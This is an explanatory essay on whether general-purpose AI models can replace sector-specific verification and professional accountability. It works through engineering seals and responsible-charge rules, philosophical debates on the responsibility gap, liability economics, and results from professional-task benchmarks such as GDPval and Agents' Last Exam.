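# Can general AI capability replace sector-specific checking and accountability?

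## What a professional does when signing off work

In most countries, the law requires a licensed professional to approve certain kinds of work before people can rely on them. A pharmacist dispenses an antibiotic on a prescriber's signature. A city issues a building permit for a large hall after an engineer has sealed the drawings. A lawyer signs the briefs they file, and investors look for an auditor's opinion before they trust a listed company's accounts. The signature lets strangers rely on work they cannot judge themselves, and shows them whom to go to if it proves wrong.

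AI models now draft documents of all these kinds. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors told its licensees that AI-generated work, including plans and technical analyses, had noticeably increased nationwide. The next step would be to let a model check and approve the work too, relying on its general capability, which is its ability to do many kinds of task without being built or certified for any particular one. Whether that is enough depends on what the signature stands for, and a professional who signs is usually doing several jobs at once.

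Professional work involves four tasks. First, someone does the work, such as drawing a beam or drafting a brief. Second, someone checks it. Sector-specific verification means the checks a sector requires before anyone relies on the work, such as a clinical trial for a new drug or an independent design review for a bridge. Third, a named person or firm signs off the work, which means approving it for use and taking responsibility for it. Fourth, someone answers for the work if it goes wrong. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, is one part of accountability, though people often mistake it for the whole.

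### A structural engineer seals a drawing

Suppose a school wants an upstairs assembly hall for 400 people. A junior designer has to size a steel beam that spans 30 feet and carries a strip of floor 10 feet wide. The floor weighs 80 pounds per square foot. US designers normally allow another 100 pounds per square foot for the people and furniture in an assembly hall with movable seats, then multiply the floor's weight by 1.2 and the allowance by 1.6 as a safety margin. That gives 1.2 × 80 + 1.6 × 100 = 256 pounds per square foot, or 2,560 pounds on every foot of the beam. For a beam resting on two supports under an even load w over a span L, the largest bending moment is wL²/8, which comes to 288,000 foot-pounds. The designer looks up a steel section that can withstand that moment.

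Now suppose an early floor plan labelled the room as a classroom, for which the usual allowance is only 40 pounds per square foot. Using that plan, the designer calculates a load of 160 pounds per square foot and a moment of 180,000 foot-pounds. The arithmetic is correct, but the beam has only five-eighths of the strength it needs.

The engineer finds this mistake by asking the school what the room is for, or by opening the architect's current drawings. Either would be an independent check, meaning one whose errors do not have the same causes as the errors in the work. Running the calculation again or using better software will not find the mistake. In *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, written for the federation Engineers Europe, Cortis, Edman and colleagues distinguish verification, which tests whether a result is correct, from validation, which tests whether it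 suits its purpose. In their terms, the classroom beam passes verification but fails validation. The checks that sectors require generally cover both.

When the engineer is satisfied, she seals the drawing. US states draw on the *Model Rules* (2022) of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards of all the states and territories. Under these rules, she must put her seal, signature and the date on every final document she presents to a client or a public agency, to certify that she did the work or had charge of it. A working drawing can leave the office without a seal only if large bold letters mark it as preliminary and not for construction. Where several engineers contribute, each seals the sheets they are responsible for. If she signs digitally, any later change to the data in the file must invalidate the signature. Her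 approval therefore applies to one version of one document, and the public can identify her because the seal carries her name, her licence number and the state that licensed her.

An engineer answers for her work later, if at all. If the floor sags, for example, a parent can complain to the licensing board, because NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) lets any person or organisation file a written complaint against a licensee. The board, or a committee it appoints, reviews the complaint and decides whether to bring charges. Unless the board dismisses or settles the charges, it holds a hearing. It must give the engineer at least 30 days' notice, and she may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine those against her. If a majority of the board sustains the charges, it can reprimand or fine her, put her on probation, or suspend or revoke her licence. She can appeal to a court. This process makes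 her accountable, since others can question her, judge her and impose a penalty that she would feel.

The school may also sue for the cost of a stronger beam. In a negligence suit, the court would compare the engineer's conduct with the standard of care, which is what a reasonable professional would have done in her place. This liability is separate from discipline, and an engineer can face either without the other. Her insurer may pay for the new beam while she keeps her licence. The board can also discipline an engineer for sealing a drawing that she neither prepared nor had charge of, even if the building never fails and nobody loses money.

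### Responsible charge

The phrase "had charge of" has a technical meaning. NCEES defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the engineering work, and its rules require the engineer to meet and document four conditions. The client must bring the request to the engineer or her firm. She must supervise the preparation of the documents and contribute to them before they are complete. She must review the final version. She must also have the authority to make any necessary changes, and must make them.

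Carefully reading a finished drawing therefore meets the condition on final review but not the one on supervision. The position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) says more bluntly that reviewing documents after they are prepared, without involvement in the design, does not count as responsible charge. The engineer in responsible charge takes an active part from conception to completion, and makes the engineering decisions personally or through people she directs.

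NSPE's short statement gives no reason for its position, but the hall beam example suggests one. The drawing shows a steel section and its length, but it may not show that someone mistook the room for a classroom. A reviewer who sees only the drawing can tell whether the beam looks sensible for a floor of that span, and a beam sized for a classroom does. The mistaken assumption was made weeks earlier, when whoever was talking to the school was best placed to catch it. Oregon Administrative Rules, in *Responsible Charge*, list the acts by which an engineer shows supervision and control, and several of them happen well before there is a drawing to review: choosing the method, setting up quality controls, and communicating with clients.

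A late reviewer could ask for the calculations and the brief and go through everything from the start, and the rules allow for this. Under the NCEES wording, when the original engineer is no longer available, a successor may take charge of the work by performing all the professional services again. This means assembling a complete design file with its own design criteria, calculations and building code research. The successor may keep only the drafting and similar non-professional work, and bears the burden of proof. An engineer can therefore take responsibility for a stranger's finished design, but doing so takes almost as much work as designing it.

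State boards emphasize different things. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) explained an amended rule that no longer refers to employees and instead requires full professional knowledge and control of the work. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) apply the same requirement to AI output, which the engineer must be able to reproduce without the tool. The Florida Administrative Code requires the engineer to know the technical abilities of the staff who do the work and be satisfied with them. This wording lets the engineer rely more on a capable subordinate than NSPE's does, though she must still show that she was answerable for the subordinate's work.

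States also differ on whether their definition of responsible charge ties control of the work to its legal consequences. The California Business and Professions Code defines responsible charge as independent control and direction of the work, and adds that the phrase does not refer to financial liability. The Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility for the work in its definition. Engineers in the two states may still do the same work and owe much the same to an injured client.

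All of these texts set out what engineers must do. They are not evidence of what engineers actually do when they are busy, and some sealed drawings may not have received the attention the rules describe.

The rules also don't require a licensed engineer for every check. In NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), a task force on structural practice rated four activities by how much engineering judgement they need and how much danger the public faces if someone does them badly. It rated commissioning a building's systems low on both and listed contractors and agencies as the people who typically do it. Construction oversight needed little judgement but carried moderate risk, and the task force listed contractors and inspectors for it. Certified inspectors carry out routine inspections. Only assessing a structure's condition, which needed high judgement and carried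 high to severe risk, went to licensed engineers. The ratings are one committee's opinion in support of a proposed amendment, but they describe a profession that already leaves much of its checking to people with narrower qualifications and reserves the licence for work that written rules don't fully cover.

### Prescriptions, court filings and audit opinions

Other professions divide the same four jobs differently. The table shows the usual arrangement in the United States before these professions used AI tools, though details vary by state and type of case.

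| Work | Who does it | Who checks it, and against what outside evidence | Who approves it | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural drawing | Engineer and staff | The engineer in charge, then often a city plan reviewer, against the site, the client's brief and the building code | The engineer who seals it | Licensing board; civil courts |
| Prescription | Doctor or other prescriber | The prescriber, against an examination of the patient and test results; then a pharmacist, against the patient's record of medicines | The prescriber signs; the pharmacist releases the drug | Medical and pharmacy boards; civil courts |
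| Court filing | Lawyer and assistants | The signing lawyer, against the law report and the client's documents; then the opponent and the judge | The lawyer who signs it | The court itself; the bar's disciplinary body; a client who sues |
| Audit opinion | Managers prepare the accounts; auditors write the opinion | The audit team, against a bank's confirmation, a stock count and invoices; often a second partner from outside the team | The partner in charge, in the firm's name | Audit regulators; state accountancy boards; civil courts |

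Every document has an entry in the last column, because for each one there is a body that can summon the person who signed it. For a court filing, the judge who reads the document can do this.

The middle column varies more. A pharmacist has not examined the patient but may have a record of drugs that the doctor didn't know about, and so can catch an interaction that the doctor missed. A lawyer's opponent has good reason to look up a quoted case, and may find that it holds the opposite of what the lawyer claimed. These second readers are useful because they have different information or motives, and only incidentally because they are clever.

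An engineer may seal a design only if she took part in it, but an auditor must have had no part in preparing the accounts, because she would then be checking her own work. Although the auditor comes in later, she can rely on evidence from outside the company. She writes to the bank, for example, and the bank replies to her directly so that the company cannot alter the figure. She is also responsible only for her opinion and the testing behind it, while the managers remain responsible for the accounts themselves. Early involvement is therefore one sector's solution, not a requirement for sign-off everywhere. In all four arrangements, however, somebody checks something beyond the document, such as a patient, a bank balance or the use of a room.

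### Checking and answering

Whether general capability can replace sector-specific checking and accountability involves two questions, whether a model can do the checking and whether it can answer for the result. Experiments can address the first, and the result may well differ between a beam and a prescription, or between one year's models and the next year's. More testing will not settle the second, which depends on whether anyone can call the model to account, what a penalty would mean to it, and who pays. A model might catch the classroom error more reliably than any engineer and still leave the school with nobody to bring before a board. A company might offer to pay for every collapse, but that would not prevent one if its model missed the error each time.

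Professions require the person accountable for work to be competent, but competence alone does not make someone accountable. Under the NCEES rules, an engineer may not seal a document on a subject in which she lacks competence, or one prepared outside her responsible charge, however well she knows the subject. An engineer who retires her licence knows just as much the next day but may no longer practise. If an engineer with no licence in the state has sealed a standard design in her home jurisdiction, a local licensee who wants to use it must follow the procedure for taking over another engineer's work and perform the professional services again, even though nobody doubts the first engineer's competence. Engineer interns, who have a degree and have passed an examination, may not practise as professional engineers either, but they are a weaker example because the boards also require years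 of experience, which is a kind of competence.

Becoming answerable for work takes an act beyond acquiring the skill to do it. NCEES defines a professional engineer as someone who has the required education, training and experience, has passed the examinations, and holds a licence from the board. By taking the licence, the engineer accepts the board's power to revoke it. A board or court can also hold an unlicensed designer answerable, but this is because he undertook the work, regardless of his skill.

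The accountable party can be a firm rather than a human being. Under the model law, a firm can hold a certificate of authorisation, and the board has disciplinary procedures for both firms and individuals. The firm designates a licensed individual as its managing agent. Engineering regulation has therefore long allowed an accountable party that cannot do engineering calculations itself, provided that a licensed person whom the board can discipline takes responsibility for it.

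## Arguments about whether a capable system can be accountable

If an AI model checked and approved an engineering drawing, the company behind the model might answer for the drawing as an engineering firm does. Whether that would be enough depends on what people want from accountability.

### What accountability is for

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) likewise defines accountability by the powers to question, discuss and sanction. Accountability serves at least five purposes, all of which apply to the engineer who seals the beam for the school's assembly hall. First, the prospect of a penalty gives her a reason to take care, so she asks the school what the room is for. Second, if she assumes it is a classroom and the floor sags, the board can ask why, and her answer may help others avoid the mistake. Third, the school can recover the cost of a stronger beam. Fourth, the board can revoke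 her licence, which protects her next client. Fifth, when a client presses her to approve a lighter beam to save money, she can refuse and point to the licence she would lose. The same rules bind every other licensed engineer, so the client cannot easily find one who will agree.

Institutions often provide one of these without the others. A compensation fund pays victims without questioning anybody, and a public inquiry questions people but doesn't award compensation. An AI model and its developer might also provide only some of them.

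### Sanctioning a machine

The best-known argument against letting machines decide is that a computer can never be held accountable and therefore must never make a management decision. It comes from a typed page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, collected what is known about the page's origin. A Twitter user apparently first posted a picture of it in February 2017, and later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times and found no copy. The page may be genuine, since IBM's branch offices often produced material that nobody archived, but it is poor evidence of IBM's policy.

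The argument also works only if whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it, which the page does not state. But employers already answer for their employees' mistakes.

Two papers from August 2026 defend the claim that a computer cannot be accountable. After a model causes harm, engineers may update it, restrict its use or shut it down. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) accepts that these steps can improve behaviour a great deal, but denies that they punish the model. It argues that a sanction matters to a person because it can change her own future, whereas an update changes a product. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, calls the problem sanction incapacity. One engineering manager said, "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". The paper argues that nobody can sue or fine an AI system because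 it has no legal personhood, and that it has no concept of punishment.

One reply is to give the system something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could manage and that capped the owner's liability. An AI agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. This would compensate victims, but it would deter the agent only if the risk of losing the money changed its behaviour, which developers would have to show by experiment. Because liability would be capped, a victim whose loss exceeded the fund would be only partly compensated.

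Another reply is that sanctions exist to change behaviour, and an update does this more dependably than a fine. If a developer corrects how a model reads room labels, every copy is corrected at once, while disciplining one engineer may teach her colleagues nothing. But a developer that loses nothing when its model gets beams wrong may leave the fault alone. The argument about sanctions therefore shows that the model is a poor candidate for the accountable party, but not that a person must sign every drawing, because the developer could pay the fine and face the board.

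*How to Count AIs* (2026) doubts that this will be enough. It argues that even if the people behind AI agents are easy to find, solvent and within a court's reach, the agents will pursue goals in ways those people cannot predict, so the law will also need to act on the agents themselves. The law must first divide AI systems into distinct agents with stable goals, then attribute actions to them. The proposal assumes that such agents will exist. It is less relevant to a model that a design office uses to check one drawing at a time than to agents that trade and make contracts for months without supervision.

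### The responsibility gap and its critics

Blaming the developer raises a problem that philosophers have discussed for two decades. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Someone who follows the manual for an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

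A machine that learns fits neither rule. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it began operating. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that it cannot justly hold anyone responsible for some harms.

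Unlike the lift, most language models have internal settings that developers fix before release. A developer still cannot predict what a model will conclude from one school's plans. But it decides how to test the model and what work to sell it for, so it has more control than Matthias allows.

The responsibility gap also concerns blame more than money. Matthias discussed moral and legal responsibility together, but a legislature can make a manufacturer pay for harm that the manufacturer could not foresee. He acknowledged that societies already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through taxes and insurance. He later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

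Other philosophers deny that there is a gap in responsibility. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that AI creates too many responsible people. On his view, anyone who causes a harm that they had a duty to guard against is answerable for it, even without fault. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver may deserve no blame, but he owes the parents an account of what happened and how he took care, and an acknowledgement of his part in it. If a self-driving lorry hits someone, Kiener would hold the software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users answerable.

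Kiener concedes that such abundance is hard to manage in practice. A professional seal is one way to manage it, because it identifies one accountable person, before anything goes wrong, among the dozens who may have influenced a beam.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also reject the responsibility gap. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They focus on whether the machine keeps risk to a morally acceptable level. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that some gaps are welcome. When every option is terrible, as when two patients need the last intensive-care bed, handing the choice to a machine may spare a person the burden of making it. Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create gaps but thinks these need not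 trouble anyone. Champagne replies, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, that calling something a responsibility gap already implies that something is wrong.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace much of this dispute to an older one about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, matter to responsibility. People who think that being responsible means being a fit target for resentment will find a gap wherever no person deserves it, while those who think it means owing an explanation or a payment will usually find a company that can provide them. Licensing boards and courts mostly need the explanation and the payment, so for professional work the critics who doubt that there is a gap have the stronger argument.

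### Measured reliability plus strict liability

The case for substitution starts from the client's inability to judge expert work, even after paying for it. Economists call such services credence goods. A school that hires an engineer, for example, relies on her training and on the penalties she would face. If the school knew her error rate, it might not care about either.

Nobody can measure that rate well for one engineer. If an inspector rechecks 200 of her drawings and finds no serious error, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident only that her true rate is below about 1.5 per cent (3 divided by 200). A developer can run one version of a model on 100,000 drawings with known answers. If it makes no errors, the same rule gives a limit of 0.003 per cent. If it makes 100 errors, its rate is close to 0.1 per cent, plus or minus about 0.02 percentage points. On this argument, accountability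 has been a proxy for reliability, and better measurement makes the proxy unnecessary.

Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm its product causes even if nobody was careless, would then cover the remaining errors. This could be an improvement for the school, because in a negligence suit an engineer who met the standard of care owes nothing, even if the beam is too weak.

The measurement half of the argument holds only if the test drawings resemble real ones. If every room in the test set is labelled correctly, the test can't show how a model handles a hall mislabelled as a classroom. The developer must also repeat the test whenever it changes the model. If both conditions are met, a measured error rate is better evidence of competence than a licence, and the case for the licence has to rest on its other purposes.

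Compensation is the easiest of these for a company to supply. It can promise to pay claims without disputing them, and it may have more money than a small engineering practice. The company can also take care in the model's place, by testing and correcting it, provided that mistakes cost the company enough.

Questioning is harder, because the school wants to know why this beam was too weak, whereas a company can send a witness to a hearing, hand over records and report how often the model misreads plans. Matthias foresaw this difficulty, writing that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, the figure does not rule out error or determine who is responsible. Kiener's standard is easier to meet, since a company officer can explain what precautions the firm took and acknowledge its part. Explaining the particular assumption requires either a record of how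 the model reached it or an explanation from the model that matches what it did.

A ban would be harder to enforce against an AI system than against a human practitioner. People cannot easily change their faces, fingerprints and acquaintances, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that AI agents lack this "identity friction". A developer could withdraw a banned model and release a slightly altered version under a new name. A regulator would do better to license the developer or require fresh tests of every version. Misra (2024), in the trade-magazine article *Licensing AI Agents*, proposes examinations and regular recertification for AI systems but would still make a licensed human ultimately responsible for what the systems do.

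Banning a model would also have wider effects than striking off one engineer, whose clients can go to someone else. If half the design offices in a state rely on one model, banning it could halt their work, so a regulator may hesitate even when the case for a ban is good.

Making a company pay for harm is least effective at ensuring that someone will refuse a client. A model has no income or career to protect, so a client cannot pressure it by threatening to take the work elsewhere, and the AI developer could set it to reject every undersized beam. But the AI developer controls the settings and earns its money from the client. An engineer who works for a property developer or a builder has her own licence to protect, which gives her a reason to disobey her employer. Strict liability gives the AI developer a similar reason to refuse a client only when it expects the harm to cost more than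 the client's business is worth, and a client who wants to hide a defect until the building is sold may be profitable.

### The moral crumple zone

Organisations can try to keep all five purposes by having a professional sign whatever the model produces. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person in that position, the human operator nearest to a highly automated system, can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

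One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed human error in a headline. Later inquiries found that the control room had given the operators misleading information and that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

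The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two fairly junior pilots in control. They had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and they stalled the plane and could not recover it. The autopilot had met its certification standard, which requires only that it give the pilot a specified time to take over. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even when the autopilot does most of the flying.

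Operators are not always blamed for accidents. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the press blamed its software. By then, investigators had spent months on the causes and found the manufacturer at fault. Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and a few well-known accidents cannot show how often the wrong person is blamed. Elish also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. A system can therefore become more reliable while its operators are treated less fairly.

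The same could happen to an engineer who signs off on a model's designs. Suppose her employer sends her forty beams each eight-hour day. She has twelve minutes for each, which is enough to see whether a beam looks sensible but not to call every client. If the classroom mistake gets through, her seal is on the drawing, although the assumption came from the model and her employer set the pace. The more design decisions are left to the model, the less she could have done about the result and the less fair it is to blame her.

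The rules on responsible charge guard against this by requiring the engineer to take part before the drawing is complete. They also limit how much time the model can save. Matthias made a similar point about a program that diagnosed lung cancer where no senior pathologist was available. He wrote that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. His claim is too strong for engineering, where a model may save many hours of drafting and calculation even if the engineer still talks to the client. It is closer to the truth for services whose whole appeal is that no expert looks at the case.

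### When checking pays

A penalty will lead a self-interested professional to check her work if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, outweighs the burden of checking.

Suppose a proper check of the beam takes $600 worth of the engineer's time. Without it, 2 per cent of her drawings contain a serious mistake and clients can prove half of those, so her chance of being caught on any one unchecked drawing is 1 per cent. If a proven mistake costs her $200,000, skipping the check costs her $2,000 on average, so she checks. If clients could prove only a tenth of the mistakes, the average cost would fall to $400, and she would save money by skipping the check.

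A licence can restore her incentive to check. Suppose that one proven mistake in ten leads to the loss of her licence, which is worth $1.5 million to her. That adds $150,000 to the average penalty and raises the expected cost of skipping the check from $400 to $700. Liability insurance would reduce the effect of the original $200,000 penalty, but it would not give her back her licence. The calculation leaves out conscience and pride, which would lead many engineers to make the check anyway.

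Suppose a developer's model checks 10,000 drawings a year, and the developer has $50 million. If one drawing in a thousand contains a mistake that costs $200,000, the developer owes about $2 million a year, which it can afford. It would save money by paying $500,000 a year for a testing programme that prevented these mistakes. That is $50 a drawing, compared with $600 for the engineer's check. When errors are scattered and clients can prove them, strict liability works well, arguably better than it does for individual engineers.

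The result changes if the errors happen all at once. Suppose the model makes no serious mistakes in most years, but each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a hidden flaw spoils all 10,000 drawings. The average loss is still $2 million a year, but when the flaw appears, the loss is $2 billion and the developer can pay only $50 million, or 2.5 cents on the dollar. The developer's own expected cost is only $50,000 a year, so the $500,000 testing programme no longer saves it money. Even if it also stood to lose $300 million in future business, its expected cost would rise only to $350,000 a year.

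A higher fine would not help, because the developer could not pay it. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. A flaw that spoils every drawing is an extreme case, but one that spoiled 5% of them would still cause $100 million of damage, twice what the developer has. A very large AI company could pay that, but a small firm selling an engineering product built on its model might not be able to. Insurance or compulsory reserves could increase the amount such a firm could pay.

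### When the reviewer uses the same model

The calculation for the scattered errors assumed that clients could prove them. In *Three Ceilings*, Bauer (2026) asks what happens if the expert who investigates a failure relies on the same model that caused it. The paper is economic theory, and its numbers are illustrative calibrations. Bauer declares that he runs a compliance advisory firm.

Bauer considers a firm that promises to pay a fixed sum if its work fails. To compensate the client in full on average, the sum must be at least the loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. If a weak beam costs $200,000 and the client can prove 85 per cent of failures, the promise must be worth about $235,000. Bauer then reduces the chance of proof to allow for shared models:

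θ = θ₀ × (1 − ξκ)

Here θ₀ is the chance of proof with an independent reviewer, κ is the share of errors that models have in common, and ξ is how much the reviewer relies on the same model as the firm. If θ₀ is 0.85, κ is 0.6 and ξ is 0.5, the chance of proof falls to about 60 per cent, and the promise must rise to about $336,000.

The firm may be unable to make such a promise, because courts in some countries refuse to enforce agreed payments far above the loss. Bauer treats US law as allowing roughly the loss itself, which is too little whenever proof is less than certain, and English law as allowing 1.2 to 4 times the loss. The firm's funds also limit what it can promise, and they tend to be the tighter limit on large jobs, while the law tends to be tighter on small ones. In Bauer's calibration, a law firm that can pay 20 million can promise at most twice the value of a matter worth 10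 million, or less than a third of that value if its insurer excludes AI errors.

Better investigative tools would not solve the problem. If all the remaining errors were common ones and ξ were 0.5, even a reviewer who could prove every other kind of failure would miss half of them. Bauer therefore recommends that reviewers use models with different weights, training data and providers. The argument depends on how strongly models' errors coincide, which has to be measured, and Bauer accepts that it would fail if the models were genuinely independent. It also does not apply to deterministic checks, such as reconciling accounts against an independent ledger, because they do not rely on the model.

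Clients can also learn something about the people behind a service from its promise to pay. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, argues that a firm whose staff can rescue a job when the model fails will pay out less often, so it can afford to promise more. Keeping those staff skilled gets harder as the model improves. Bauer assumes that they learn only from failures, and gives the share of cases that people must work through to keep their skill as γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the model's failure rate, φ is how fast practice on failures builds skill, and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, the share is 77 per cent when the model fails on 30 per cent of cases and 99 per cent when it fails on 1 per cent. Training staff on staged failures, as pilots are trained in simulators, would lower these figures.

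In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) distinguish where a user gives an AI agent a task from where someone reviews the result and takes responsibility for it. Cheap AI agents can change where users assign tasks without changing where review and responsibility sit. In their theory, which they illustrate with examples but do not test on data, the outcome depends on how much it costs to check the work and how easily responsibility can pass to another firm. An audit firm might keep the audit opinion in-house but buy document extraction from an outside supplier, because its staff can compare the extracted figures with the invoices. A general-purpose model that drafted the opinion perfectly would not change this unless its supplier could also produce the supporting evidence and the law allowed the supplier to sign.

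## Tests of models on professional tasks

Since 2025, several groups have tested how well general models do professional work, using tasks that working professionals wrote. Their results seem to conflict. In one test, experts rate the best models' work at least as highly as a human professional's in more than 80% of comparisons. In others, the best models get everything right on a third to a half of the tasks.

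### GDPval

The higher scores come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US economic output. Within each sector, these are the occupations that earn the most in total and work mainly on computers. They include lawyers, auditors, pharmacists, nurses and mechanical engineers, but not doctors or structural engineers.

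Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document or other product the professional made in response. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and the main scores come from this public set.

To score a model, another expert in the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks the model's work against the human's without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Each model attempts each task three times, and three experts judge each attempt. The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned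 its own name.

In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of its comparisons. The slides for *GDPval* at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, list the top model at roughly 74 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 reached 84.9 per cent in April 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80.3 per cent. OpenAI was reporting results for its own product on its own test, but it also published a high score for a competitor, and the rise is too large to be noise.

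The scores depend on presentation as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in 2025 largely because experts liked its formatting and slide layouts, although GPT-5 followed instructions and calculated more accurately. When Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a long set of instructions, mostly about checking the layout of its files, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

Other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost and rated about 29 per cent of its attempts as unfit for use, including roughly 3 per cent that they called catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical harm. GPT-5 lost at most 61 per cent of its comparisons, so catastrophic failures in its losing work made up at most about 1.8 per cent of all its work. The total could be higher, because the experts did not rate the work that had won, and a well-presented document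 can also contain a dangerous mistake. The experts did not rate the human work on this scale either, so nobody knows whether the professionals did better.

The requests are also clearer than most real ones. Experts rated 89 per cent of the public tasks as well specified, and the test leaves out work that depends on talking to other people. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. A GDPval task based on the school's beam would probably state that the room is an assembly hall. The designer's mistake could then hardly arise, and a model could score well without showing that it would have asked what the room was for.

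GDPval also reports that experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do one of the public tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so it was 90 times as fast as the expert. But if the expert reviews every attempt and redoes the 61 per cent that fall short, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, and the work goes only 1.12 times as fast. Even if no attempt needed redoing, the work would go only about 3.6 times as fast, because review would still take 109 minutes. As models improve, review takes up a growing share of the remaining time, so firms have more reason to skip it.

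### Tests that require everything to be right

Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *GDP.pdf*. They work at Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Professionals in ten fields, including law, insurance and construction, supplied 100 questions about documents from their own work, such as leases, floor plans and dosage tables. For each question, an expert wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria for a good answer, and a model passes only if its answer meets all of them. A second language model marks each answer, one criterion at a time.

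In July 2026 the best of 17 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 30.7 per cent of the time. Scores have risen slowly since. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of models, found in September that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31 per cent of attempts. By November GPT-6.1 Sol led the leaderboard for Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* with 35 per cent. In separate runs by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Neon came first with 33.4 per cent.

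Many of the wrong answers looked right. In one insurance question, a driver who lived full-time in a recreational vehicle caused a collision. The models interpreted the policy's main clause correctly but missed the exclusions for vehicles used as a home, so their answers wrongly treated the accident as covered. For a question about drilling a particular titanium pipe, every model recommended brad-point bits, which are sensible for general machining, although the attached document advised against them. Because the models all made the same mistake, using a second one to check the first would not have helped. Surge AI also describes an insurance claim in which models placed a house inside a hailstorm's path when the map showed it outside, then presented their conclusions in a tidy table.

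The pass rates don't show how often models fail at ordinary work, because Surge AI kept a question only if at least two leading models had made a serious mistake on it. The models also had no tools, so they could not enlarge a floor plan or write a program to sort a table. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a similar test that uses spreadsheets, lets the model work on the file, but it also started from tasks on which leading models had failed.

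For the test in *Agents' Last Exam*, a group led by the University of California, Berkeley (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The model works on a virtual computer with the files and software that the job requires. Fixed programs mark most of the results against a reference that the model can't see. Many tasks have a condition that the work must satisfy before it earns any credit. In a machining task, for example, a tool path that would cause a collision scores zero, however smooth the finished surface. This scoring is closer to how an engineer approves a drawing than averaging good and bad points would be.

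In June 2026 the leader on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* was OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5, which earned full marks on 24 per cent of the tasks overall and on none of the 38 hardest. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads the archived leaderboard for that version with 38.2 per cent, so the best score rose by more than half in a few months, much faster than on GDP.pdf. In late November Gemini 4 Carbon led *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* with 45.9 per cent, but that version has a different set of 122 tasks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on the first.

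Sun and colleagues found that about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge of the field, since the model often improvised a script instead of using the software a specialist would choose. This suggests that general capability had not yet replaced specialist knowledge, though the evidence comes from one model that newer ones have surpassed.

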